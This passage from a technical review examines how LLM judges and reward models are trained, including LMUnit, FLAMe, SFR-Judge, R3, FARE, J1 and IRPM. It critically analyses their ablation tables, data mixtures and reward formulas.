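| 8B, with preference loss too | 60.02 | 64.46 | 91.26 | 83.23 | 71.54 | 77.44 |
| 70B, SFT | 69.09 | 67.14 | 90.83 | 89.98 | 76.15 | 81.18 |
| 70B, with squared error | 70.25 | 67.34 | 87.59 | 91.03 | 75.77 | 80.95 |
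| 70B, with preference loss too | 72.03 | 67.69 | 89.00 | 91.56 | 76.15 | 81.68 |

The average includes a sixth test, the company's internal set of unit tests, where every version scored between 93.6 and 94.3.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that each loss brings "modest but consistent improvements". I̶n̶ fact neither added loss improved the average at both sizes.

At 8 billion parameters, adding the squared error to SFT raised the FLASK score by nine points and the average by 3.2, and then adding the preference loss lowered the average by 0.3. At 70 billion, the squared error lowered the average by 0.2 and the preference loss raised it by 0.7. With all three losses, the average was higher than with SFT alone at both sizes, by 2.9 points at 8 billion and 0.5 at 70 billion. But the larger model's InfoBench score fell from 90.83 with SFT alone to 89.00 with all three losses.

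The squared error may help the smaller model more because the larger one had already learned from SFT that a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. With SFT alone, the larger model scored almost 18 points higher than the smaller one on FLASK.

The preference loss had surprisingly little effect on comparisons, the task it seems best suited to. Adding it lowered the smaller model's RewardBench score by 0.2 points and raised the larger model's by 0.5. The training pairs come with ratings, so a judge that learns the ratings has already learned most of what it could learn from the preferences. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so I would not read much into differences of half a point.

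### What the data mixture contributes

The choice of data made a much bigger difference. These are results for the 70-billion-parameter model with different parts of the mixture:

| Training data | FLASK | BiGGen Bench | RewardBench | LFQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: HelpSteer2 | 57.00 | 42.26 | 91.31 | 69.23 | 73.86 |
| Ratings: HelpSteer2, synthetic without rubrics | 47.00 | 42.00 | 86.00 | 69.00 | 71.11 |
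| Ratings: HelpSteer2, Prometheus | 64.90 | 59.27 | 91.40 | 71.15 | 77.94 |
| Ratings: HelpSteer2, Prometheus, synthetic with rubrics | 71.60 | 67.94 | 91.70 | 73.50 | 81.46 |
| Preferences: HelpSteer2 | 59.26 | 44.00 | 90.54 | 69.62 | 74.18 |
| Preferences: HelpSteer2, synthetic without rubrics | 64.89 | 62.13 | 91.49 | 69.23 | 78.22 |
| Full mixture | 72.03 | 67.69 | 91.56 | 76.15 | 81.68 |

The HelpSteer2 ratings alone are enough for RewardBench, where no other mixture scores half a point higher. They are far from sufficient for scoring answers against specific criteria, since adding the ratings from Prometheus and the synthetic rubrics raises the correlation on BiGGen Bench from 42 to 68. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format, because FLASK and BiGGen Bench also supply a question and a description of each score from 1 to 5.

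The synthetic pairs without rubrics lowered the average by 2.75 points when the team used them as ratings, but raised it by 4.04 when the team used them as preferences. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between the two answers. In other words, a language model can quite reliably make one answer better than another, but without a rubric it has no firm standard for rating the better one a 4 or a 5. Training on preferences uses only the order of the two answers, which is the reliable part of the label.

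Even so, preferences add little once the judge has good ratings. Training on ratings alone, with rubrics, gives a score of 81.46, which is 0.22 below the full mixture. The full mixture is ahead by 2.65 points on LFQA and 0.43 on FLASK, and slightly behind on the other four tests. The LFQA scores are consistent with a test set of 260 pairs, so the gain there would be about seven pairs, which could easily be luck.

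The evidence for combining ratings and preferences in one judge is therefore weaker than LMUnit's headline results suggest. The strongest evidence is that adding rubric-based scoring did not make the model worse at comparisons.

### Adding up several tests

To compare answers on RewardBench, a developer can ask LMUnit one broad question about each answer, or ask several narrower ones and combine the scores. Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote eight general tests, which cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, clarity, thoroughness, brevity, engagement and ethics. The combined score of an answer r is

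f(r) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(r), for i from 1 to 8

where sᵢ(r) is its score on test i and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1.

As with the weighted criteria in the first section, the choice of weights can change which answer wins.

To find good weights, the team took pairs of answers with known human preferences and looked for the weights that most often put the preferred answer first. They used Bayesian optimization because ordinary gradient training doesn't work here. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the accuracy doesn't change. The program tries some weights, records the accuracy, fits a statistical model to all the results so far, and picks the next weights by their chance of beating the best yet. It repeats this 200 times. Each round takes little compute because LMUnit scores the answers on the eight tests only once and every round reuses those scores.

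The team learned the weights on half of RewardBench and tested them on the other half:

| Tests | Chat Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One general test | 86.0 | 91.6 |
| Eight general tests, equal weights | 79.9 | 91.0 |
| Eight general tests, one learned set of weights | 84.3 | 92.2 |
| Eight general tests, learned weights for each section | 86.5 | 93.4 |
| One test written for the query | 78.6 | 84.8 |
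| Eight tests written for the query, equal weights | 67.6 | 81.8 |

Splitting the judgment into eight parts did not help by itself, and it lowered the score on Chat Hard, a section of deliberately difficult pairs, by six points. Learned weights more than made up for the loss, but most of the gain over the single test depends on having separate weights for each of the benchmark's four sections. With one set of weights for all four, the gain is only 0.6 points. In ordinary use, a judge would need a way to choose which section's weights to apply to a new prompt.

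Contextual AI advertises LMUnit with an accuracy of 93.5% on RewardBench, which depends on these section weights. But the paper compares the procedure to tuning settings on the test set and cautions that the weights are not meant for use elsewhere. The held-out result shows that the weights carry over to new pairs, but those pairs come from the same benchmark. Prometheus 2, an older judge, also gained 8.6 points on RewardBench from learned weights but only 0.8 on LFQA, so the weights probably capture some features specific to RewardBench.

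The worst results came from tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each query. Using eight tests did worse than using one, and giving the earlier tests more weight recovered only 1.5 points. Perhaps the later tests covered minor points that had little to do with why people preferred an answer. More recent systems that write tests for each query have done better, partly by looking at the answers first.

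### RewardBench 2, with and without a hint

The newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five, the judge has to find the one good answer among four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

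Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran LMUnit on the benchmark both with a single question, "Is the response helpful?", and with a different question for each subset, such as "Does the response arrive at the correct solution?" for maths. The table gives the results for the version built on Qwen2.5, next to those that Malik and colleagues list for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters.

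| Subset | LMUnit, general question | LMUnit, tailored question | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 82.5 | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 45.6 | 54.4 | 66.3 |
| Maths | 69.4 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 93.3 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 86.7 | 90.1 | 81.2 |
| Average | 78.1 | 82.1 | 84.1 |

The tailored questions give LMUnit information that a general judge would not have. In the factuality subset, the bad answers are bad because they contain factual errors, and the tailored question is about those errors. A judge rating answers to a mixed stream of prompts isn't told which kind of flaw matters for each one, so it would have to choose the question itself and could choose the wrong one.

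A developer with a narrow application knows what matters, so 82.1 is a fair estimate there, but 78.1 is the better figure for general use. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, uses LMUnit to evaluate answers on five general questions, including whether the information is correct and reliable.

Tailored questions don't help every judge. Claude Opus 4 gained one point on average, but fell from 89.5 to 73.8 on safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 77.2 to 72.4 overall, and from 90.9 to 56.2 on safety. Ties might explain these drops. Malik and colleagues found that prompted judges often give several of the four answers the same rating, a problem that LMUnit's expected scores avoid.

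Saad-Falcon and colleagues rank LMUnit first, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores two points higher with about a ninth of the parameters. Without the Ties subset, the gap would be just over four points. The tie term in LMUnit's preference loss may have helped on that subset, although no experiment in the paper isolates its effect. With the general question, LMUnit would also fall behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5 in Malik and colleagues' tests.

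Other systems have since scored much higher. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7 for OpenRS, which compares answers in pairs using criteria based on the differences between them. A version that scores answers one at a time, as LMUnit does, reaches 86.1. Many judges still do poorly on the precise instruction following subset. A judge with 4 billion parameters from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* scored 55.0 on it in October 2026, and the best of the other models in that paper's comparison scored 41.9.

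Averages from different papers are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, drops the Ties subset and sets aside 100 cases from each of the others.

### Unit tests for human judges

The annotator study from the first section tested whether explicit questions also help people. One group picked the better of two answers. A second group rated each answer against a five-point description of quality before choosing, and a third answered four to eight unit tests before choosing. Four experienced annotators had written these tests for each query to check that the answers were accurate and supported by the retrieved documents.

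| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous queries | Closely split queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 71% | 0.04 | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Quality description | 80% | 0.32 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Unit tests | 86% | 0.52 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The 71% agreement is only slightly higher than guessing would probably give. The counts are consistent with groups of five people, with agreement measured as the share who sided with the majority. On that measure, five people tossing coins would average about 69%.

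The quality description accounts for more than half of the rise in kappa, so much of the benefit comes from having any shared standard. Adding the unit tests raised kappa by another 0.20. With five people in each group and only 20 queries, a few unusual annotators could have changed the result considerably.

Higher agreement doesn't mean the annotators were right more often. Everyone in the third group answered the same questions, and 89% of the time they chose the answer that passed the most tests. If the tests had left out something important, the whole group would probably have missed it. The tests also narrowed the task to accuracy and support from documents, while the first group was free to weigh style, length or anything else.

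The study with 16 developers has a similar weakness. The developers found more kinds of error with LMUnit than with ordinary judges, and they also listed more attributes of the answers, an average of 10.8 compared with 4.2. Evaluating answers through many separate questions will almost inevitably produce a longer list. Six participants also said that changes prompted by LMUnit had raised their own systems' scores by ten points or more, but the study had no comparison group that made changes without it.

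## Supervised training on many judging tasks

LMUnit uses a separate loss for each kind of label. The other main approach uses the same loss for all of them. Developers write each judging task as a text prompt with a text verdict, mix the tasks, and train one model to produce the verdicts. Most of the work is then deciding which tasks to include, in what proportions, and where to get the written reasons for the verdicts.

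### FLAMe and the large mixture

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) collected 5.3 million human judgments from published research and turned them into 102 training tasks for a judge called FLAMe. In one task, the model reads a news article and a summary of it, and answers whether the article supports everything in the summary. One summary describes a sculpted woman "sitting on a concrete plinth". The article never mentions a plinth, so the target text is "No" with a one-line explanation. A single dataset can supply several tasks. HelpSteer, for example, supplies five because it has ratings of five qualities.

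Each dataset took three or four hours to convert, partly because the team asked the original researchers about unclear points. They left out judgments written by models such as GPT-4. Such judgments can be wrong, and the terms of use may forbid training a competing model on them.

They then trained PaLM 2, a Google model with 24 billion parameters, for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples in total, less than a fifth of the pool. Larger tasks contributed more examples, but they treated any task with more than 65,536 examples as if it had only that many, which kept a few huge datasets from crowding out the rest.

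Vu and colleagues also made two versions specialized for RewardBench. FLAMe-RM is FLAMe trained for 50 more steps on four sets of comparisons, a total of 400 examples. FLAMe-Opt-RM starts again from PaLM 2 and mixes the training tasks in new proportions. To choose these proportions, the team took a partly trained FLAMe, trained it on each task separately for up to 3,000 steps, and rated how much each task helped on each part of RewardBench.

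| Model | RewardBench | HelpSteer (ratings) | ContrSearch (comparing continuations of a text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 62.9 | 20.0 | 46.0 |
| FLAMe | 86.0 | 48.4 | 69.9 |
| FLAMe-RM | 87.8 | 46.6 | 57.5 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 87.0 | 35.9 | 48.7 |

FLAMe-Opt-RM reached its RewardBench score with about 25 times fewer training examples than FLAMe. That figure excludes the search for the proportions, which could take up to 306,000 steps for 102 tasks. Vu and colleagues point out, however, that a developer runs the search only once per application and can use a smaller model for it.

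They also argue that FLAMe-Opt-RM's results on other tests show it did not overfit to RewardBench. I doubt this because, in the last two columns, it lost most of FLAMe's gain on ContrSearch and nearly half on HelpSteer. Shorter training may explain some of the loss, and the ContrSearch scores are consistent with a test of only 113 items. Still, a mixture tuned for one kind of judging can evidently be poor for another.

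### Learning from wrong verdicts

FLAMe's training contained only correct verdicts. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first version September 2024) argues that a judge should also learn from incorrect ones. To train SFR-Judge, the team had Llama 3.1 70B write 20 evaluations of each case. Evaluations that reached the known verdict became good examples, and the others became bad ones. The team then combined DPO on pairs of good and bad examples with an SFT loss on the good ones.

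The 680,000 pairs come in three forms. In 70% of them, each evaluation has a critique and a verdict. In another 15%, the team deleted the critique and changed the prompt to ask for the verdict alone. The remaining 15% reverse the task, so the model reads an evaluation and has to reconstruct the answer it was about.

The verdict-only pairs keep the wording of a long critique from drowning out the training signal from the verdict. Wang and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on the 8-billion-parameter judge:

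| Training | Comparisons (accuracy) | Yes/no judgments (accuracy) | Ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement in ratings but little of the improvement in comparisons. The verdict-only pairs added 4.6 points on comparisons, although they were a small part of the data. Reconstruction made little difference. The comparison scores in every row are somewhat inflated because, on all the pairwise benchmarks except RewardBench, the team tried both answer orders and reported the better run.

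*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) presents another judge with 8 billion parameters, trained in a similar way on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. Its developers made bad evaluations by assigning a wrong verdict and having a language model write a critique arguing for it. The critique did not match the verdict in 23.7% of the bad evaluations, compared with 0.8% of the good ones. The developers removed the mismatched good evaluations. In the final training data, 30% of the pairs had no critique.

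Selene Mini improved most on ratings, where its average correlation with the reference scores was 0.65, up from 0.47 for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by almost nine points on comparisons and about two on yes/no judgments. Its overall score of 0.756 was almost the same as SFR-Judge's 0.749, so neither way of making bad examples has a clear advantage. Both judges scored about 69 on LFQA, four points below the original Llama, so training on a broad mixture of tasks can also make a model worse at a particular one.

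### Keeping the judge's other abilities

CompassJudger-1, an open model from October 2024, could score answers, compare them, write critiques and still carry out ordinary requests. Its training data included general instructions as well as judging tasks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reused those instructions to train its successor, *CompassJudger-2*. On IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 scored 74.5, slightly above the 73.2 of the Qwen2.5 model it came from. RISE-Judge, a pairwise judge from the same Qwen family, scored 44.2. These results suggest that including general instructions helps a judge keep its ability to follow instructions, although the two judges differ in more than their data. A judge that has lost this ability may also struggle with an unfamiliar rubric.

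Zhang and colleagues also found another way to strengthen the signal from the verdict. They sampled several critiques from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, kept those with correct verdicts, and replaced the usual loss on the verdict token with

max(0, γ − log P(right verdict) + log P(wrong verdict))

This loss falls to zero once the right verdict's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by γ. It raised the average over four benchmarks from 69.90 to 72.11, but about two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark. A DPO-style loss on the same token lowered the average slightly.

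### R3: four million examples cut to 14,000

These mixtures did not always prepare a judge for problems that require reasoning. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Selene Mini scored 21.14 on JudgeBench, which is worse than guessing. R3, released in May 2025, uses far less data but adds long reasoning from a stronger model. Anugraha and colleagues built its training set in five steps:

1. They took over 4 million examples from 45 sources and selected 20,000, with a quota for each dataset.
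2. GPT-4.1 mini wrote descriptions of the scores for rating tasks that had none. It also wrote wrong answers for datasets that contained only right ones and had no multiple-choice options to borrow.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged every example and produced its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict. GPT-4.1 mini shortened any output longer than 4,096 tokens.
4. The team discarded the examples that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, which left about 14,000.
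5. For a smaller set, they also discarded examples that Qwen3-4B judged correctly five times out of five without reasoning. About 4,000 remained.

The first step used a program to avoid near-duplicates. It grouped similar requests into clusters and picked examples one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

λ · (similarity to the cluster's centre) − (1 − λ) · (similarity to the closest example already picked)

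For example, if λ is 0.5, a request with similarities of 0.9 and 0.95 scores −0.025, and one with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.2. The program picks the second, which is less typical but adds more variety.

Replacing this selection with randomly chosen examples lowered the 14-billion-parameter R3's score on RM-Bench from 83.5 to 77.0, below that of Qwen3-14B without this training. These runs used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Also with LoRA, training on the 4,000 harder examples gave 89.3 on RewardBench, compared with 90.2 for the full 14,000.

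For the main models, the team used ordinary SFT on the reasoning, explanation and verdict. The table shows each model's scores before and after training:

| Starting model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | FeedbackBench (ratings, rank correlation) | XSUM faithfulness (true/false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 → 75.2 | 74.1 → 85.2 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 57.3 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 → 80.6 | 81.8 → 87.5 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 75.9 → 66.7 |
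| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 → 81.4 | 82.7 → 88.8 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 72.5 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5 → 84.0 | 88.7 → 89.6 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 70.2 → 68.5 |

Comparisons improved for all four models, and ratings improved a little. The last column, which measures whether the judge can tell if a summary is faithful to its source, is more worrying because all three Qwen3 models did better before training. Anugraha and colleagues stress that R3 beats DeepSeek-R1 on this test, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 60.4. The R3 models may have picked up some of this weakness from DeepSeek-R1, their teacher, even though the team had removed its wrong verdicts.

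### FARE's 2.5 million examples

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce returned to very large mixtures with FARE. About 1.4 million of its examples come from existing datasets of human and model judgments. The team found that these datasets had too few tasks in which the judge checks whether an answer is correct, their comparisons were mostly about chat, and they lacked the harder problems developers now use for reinforcement learning. The team created the rest of the data to fill those gaps.

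They wrote a rubric by hand for each source, following the original annotators' instructions where these existed. They turned one source, the code-search training dataset SWERank, into a yes/no task about whether a function needs editing to address a user's issue. Under their rubric, a function can be relevant even if editing it would not fully solve the problem. Without that rule, a judge could reasonably reject many of the functions labelled as correct.

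For tool use, a program takes a correct function call and breaks it, for instance by removing an argument or changing its type. In a call for a weather forecast, it might change the number of days from 3 to "three". The correct and broken calls form a pair, and each can also serve as a yes/no example. The labels are almost certain to be right, but a program can only insert errors that someone has thought of.

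For problems with known solutions, the team graded sampled answers, as the first section described. The answers came from 12 models in six families, with varied prompts and sampling settings, so that the judge would not overfit to one model's style.

### The training loop

The data have correct verdicts but mostly lack critiques. FARE supplies its own through a method called rejection sampling:

1. Take a batch of new examples, with the same mix of tasks as the full dataset. The batch has 50,000 examples for FARE-8B and 250,000 for FARE-20B.
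2. Have the current model write four judgments of each example.
3. Keep one judgment with the correct verdict, chosen at random. If none is correct, discard the example.
4. Delete the critique from a fixed share of the judgments, and change their prompts to ask for a verdict only.
5. Sort the examples from easy (all four judgments correct) to hard (only one correct).
6. Fine-tune the current model on them with SFT.
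7. Return to the first step with the updated model and the next batch.

One pass through 2.5 million examples takes about 50 rounds for FARE-8B and 10 for FARE-20B.

The loop does not need a teacher because the starting model can already judge many cases correctly, and the known verdicts show which of its critiques to keep. Training on the model's own text also avoids using a teacher's writing, which may be quite unlike anything the student would produce. FARE-8B did have a teacher at first, though. Xu and colleagues had trouble fine-tuning the finished Qwen3-8B, so they started from its base version and first trained it on correct judgments from Qwen2.5-32B.

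The loop is also close to reinforcement learning. If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the update that raises the expected reward is the average of

reward × (gradient of the log-probability of the judgment)

Wrong judgments have zero reward, so they contribute nothing to the update, which becomes the SFT update on the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues use the same derivation to justify CompassJudger-2's loss. FARE simplifies training further by using thousands of judgments from the same version of the model before sampling again. Xu and colleagues chose this because full reinforcement learning takes more compute and easily becomes unstable. The drawback is that FARE never learns directly from its wrong judgments, whereas GRPO makes them less likely whenever a group contains both right and wrong ones.

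### The examples that FARE discards

If a model judges an example correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If the model judges an example correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is 94% when p is 0.5, but only 19% when p is 0.05. FARE therefore discards mostly the examples that are hardest for the model, which may be the ones it could learn the most from. GRPO would also learn nothing from four wrong attempts, but FARE uses each example in only one batch, so an example the model fails in the first round does not come back after the model has improved. R3 similarly lost about 6,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong.

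The filter also affects the tasks unequally. In a comparison, a model that guesses four times has a 94% chance of being right at least once, and training may then reinforce a critique that reached the right answer by luck. A ten-step maths solution has 11 possible verdicts, so the same chance is only 32%. The examples that survive probably include fewer step-by-step tasks than the team intended, and more bad critiques of pairs. Deleting some of the critiques limits the number of bad ones. Xu and colleagues do not measure what the discarded examples would have added, but a developer could test this with little extra work by putting them into a later batch.

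Even with these losses, both models improved on every benchmark in this table. VerifyBench-Hard tests whether a judge can recognize that an answer agrees with a reference solution.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B after its first training | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.29 | 55.71 | 59.43 | 64.29 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 78.07 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
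| When2Call | 59.67 | 80.33 | 61.33 | 76.67 |
| ProcessBench | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

The gains on When2Call are among the largest, but FARE's training data include preference pairs from the same project, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the task. The finished Qwen3-8B, which the team did not use, is also a stronger baseline than the version in the table, and it scored slightly higher than FARE-8B on PPE Correctness (64.8) and RM-Bench (79.9).

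### Verdict-only data and the order of examples

Xu and colleagues tried five different proportions of verdict-only data. "Pairwise" is the average of five benchmarks, and "overall" is the mean of that average and the ProcessBench score.

| Verdict-only share | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 61.36 | 61.14 | 61.56 | 62.31 | 62.67 |
| 8B, ProcessBench | 52.10 | 58.03 | 56.85 | 54.73 | 56.49 |
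| 8B, overall | 56.73 | 59.59 | 59.21 | 58.52 | 59.58 |
| 20B, pairwise | 72.51 | 70.82 | 71.97 | 72.58 | 71.59 |
| 20B, ProcessBench | 83.64 | 82.50 | 83.00 | 84.40 | 84.72 |
| 20B, overall | 78.08 | 76.66 | 77.49 | 78.49 | 78.16 |

They chose 40% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. For the smaller model, 40% beats 70% by just 0.01 points, and only because ProcessBench counts as much as the other five benchmarks together. If all six counted equally, 70% would score about a point higher. The larger model does worst at the share that is best for the smaller one. I think a wide range of shares works about equally well. SFR-Judge's results are better evidence that some verdict-only data is useful.

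For FARE-20B, removing gpt-oss's private reasoning from verdict-only examples raised the pairwise average from 67.80 to 69.81 and the ProcessBench score from 81.64 to 82.55, perhaps because the training signal then comes entirely from the verdict.

Sorting the examples from easy to hard seems to matter more. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the ProcessBench score from 53.43 to 58.03, while pairwise accuracy slipped from 61.49 to 61.14. The gain is large, but ProcessBench changed by even more between the 30% and 40% columns above, so one pair of runs can't show that sorting caused it. The gain may also come from the order of the tasks rather than from difficulty itself. Step-by-step tasks are harder to guess, so sorting by difficulty probably moves many of them to the end of each round, when the model would get its most recent practice on the skill that ProcessBench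 tests. Sorting within each task separately would show which explanation is right.

### Supervised judges in 2026

Some later recipes use teacher models again. *FairJudge*, from February 2026, uses DPO pairs in which the good evaluation comes from a stronger judge and the bad one from the current judge or a weaker one. These pairs don't require a known verdict, so developers could make them from unlabelled answers. But when the teacher is wrong and the student is right, the pairs train the student to make the teacher's mistake. SFR-Judge avoids this by checking each verdict against a label.

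*CDRRM* (March 2026) uses SFT in two stages. A model first learns to write rubrics like a teacher's. It then trains on the teacher's explanations of which answer better satisfies a rubric, so that it learns to justify its choice before making it. It only compares pairs of answers, while FARE covers five tasks, but it also learns to write the criteria that FARE's developers had to write by hand.

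## Reinforcement learning, and absolute scores learned from comparisons

Unlike FARE's training loop, reinforcement learning also learns from judgments that end in the wrong verdict. It suits judging because a program can check a verdict against a label even when nobody has written a correct rationale. GRPO needs only a number for each attempt, not the example of good reasoning that SFT requires.

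Suppose a judge compares the two answers about boiling water four times and chooses B, the better answer, in three of those attempts. The reward depends only on the verdict, but GRPO reinforces every token of those three attempts, so the reasoning that led to B also becomes more likely.

### J1: correct and consistent verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters in this way. They needed no human annotators for their 22,000 training pairs because they built each pair so that one answer was worse.

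About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model produces the worse answer by rewriting the user's request into a related but different one and answering that well. For example, one original question describes an impossible arrangement of a table, a bag and a box, and the rewritten question describes a possible one, so a good answer to the rewritten question is wrong for the original. The other 5,000 prompts are maths problems, where the worse answer is one that doesn't match the known solution.

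The team used two reward rules:

- correctness: 1 if the verdict names the better answer, otherwise 0
- consistency: 1 if the verdict is correct in both orders of presentation, otherwise 0

The second rule requires both orders of a pair to be in the same training batch, so that the program can check the two verdicts together. A judge that always picks the first answer would get an average reward of 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

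Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalizing wrong verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 60.4 over five benchmarks with the penalty and 61.8 without it. This difference is strange because GRPO's usual normalization turns rewards of 1 and −1 into the same adjusted values as rewards of 1 and 0. If every verdict was either right or wrong, the 1.4-point gap is probably chance variation between runs. Other small differences in the same experiments may also be due to chance. The judge averaged 61.0 with an extra reward for correct formatting, and 62.1 with a prompt that told it to write a plan first.

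The best evidence for reinforcement learning itself comes from a comparison with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that learned from the same kind of synthetic pairs through two rounds of DPO. These are averages over the five benchmarks:

| Size of Llama model | Before training | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 48.3 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| 70 billion | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |

GRPO did better at both sizes, though DPO already gave most of the improvement at 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner even scored slightly higher than J1, 93.8 to 93.3. One likely advantage of GRPO is that it keeps sampling from the current judge, so training corrects the judge's current mistakes instead of those from one or two rounds ago.

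### Training a scorer on comparisons

J1 also has a pointwise version, which sees one answer at a time. It is prompted to describe an ideal answer, compare the real one with that ideal, and give a score from 0 to 10, with one decimal place if needed. Training uses the same pairs as before, but splits each pair into two prompts, one per answer, and gives a reward of 1 if the better answer scores higher. This means nobody has to label the answers with absolute scores.

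The two versions did about equally well on PPE Correctness:

| Judge | Pairwise, average of the two orders | Pairwise, correct in both orders | Pointwise, better answer higher | Pointwise, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 13.0 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge is better when a verdict must stay the same after the responses are swapped, and that the pairwise judge is better when each pair appears in one random order. The second conclusion depends on counting every tie as a failure. If ties were broken by a coin toss, the pointwise Llama judge would score about 71.9, slightly below the pairwise one, and the pointwise Qwen judge would score about 75.8, slightly above the pairwise one. Training one Qwen model on both formats raised its pairwise accuracy in a single order from 74.6 to 76.8.

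The team also trained pairwise judges to write two scores, or two scores and a verdict, instead of a verdict alone. All of these performed similarly. When the jointly trained model scored two answers side by side, its scores were further apart than when it scored them separately, probably because it could compare the answers directly.

### Why comparisons have to do the work

Comparisons are much more plentiful than trustworthy ratings. People can often say which of two answers they prefer without agreeing on a scale, and a developer can create more pairs, as Meta did. For ratings to be trustworthy, annotators must agree on what a 7 means and apply that standard consistently across thousands of unrelated prompts.

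Scalar reward models and LMUnit learn scores from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. A judge that writes a critique first is hard to train this way, because its score depends on which critique it writes. Reinforcement learning needs only samples, so it can train the critique and the score together.

Another reason to train a pointwise judge is that it saves computation when the judge has to supply rewards for another model. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that the computation needed to compare every pair of answers grows quickly. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs, but a pointwise judge needs only eight scores.

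However, J1's pointwise reward doesn't always identify which scores were good, because it depends partly on which samples happen to be matched. Suppose the judge scores each answer four times, giving the preferred answer 7, 8, 6 and 7 and the other answer 6, 7, 5 and 6. If the program matches the samples in that order, the preferred answer wins every comparison, so every reward is 1 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. If the program instead matched the preferred answer's 6 with the other answer's 7, both samples would get 0, even though the judge's scores hadn't changed.

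### IRPM: each score against the other group

IRPM, which Song and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, reduces this luck by comparing each score with all the samples for the other answer. Its starting point is a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an answer has a range of possible scores. With G samples for each answer, the estimated probability that the preferred answer wins is

P ≈ (1 / G²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(cᵢ − rⱼ)

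where cᵢ is a sampled score for the preferred (chosen) answer and rⱼ is one for the other (rejected) answer. The four scores on each side above make 16 comparisons and give an estimate of 0.70.

The most successful reward in the paper is simpler. It compares each score with the other group's average:

- reward for cᵢ = +1 if cᵢ > average(r) + δ, otherwise −1
- reward for rⱼ = +1 if rⱼ < average(c) − δ, otherwise −1

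Here δ is a margin that the scores have to clear. The averages in the example are 7 and 6, and with δ at zero the rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Sampled score | Test | Reward | Value after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 7 (twice) | 7 > 6: yes | +1 | +0.58 |
| Preferred | 8 | 8 > 6: yes | +1 | +0.58 |
| Preferred | 6 | 6 > 6: no | −1 | −1.73 |
| Other | 6 (twice) | 6 < 7: yes | +1 | +0.58 |
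| Other | 7 | 7 < 7: no | −1 | −1.73 |
| Other | 5 | 5 < 7: yes | +1 | +0.58 |

GRPO normalizes each group of four separately. Training then lowers the probability of the critique that gave the preferred answer a 6 and of the critique that gave the other answer a 7. Both scores are on the wrong side of the comparison, but J1's rule could have rewarded them. An 8 for the preferred answer gets no more reward than a 7, so training doesn't encourage exaggerated scores.

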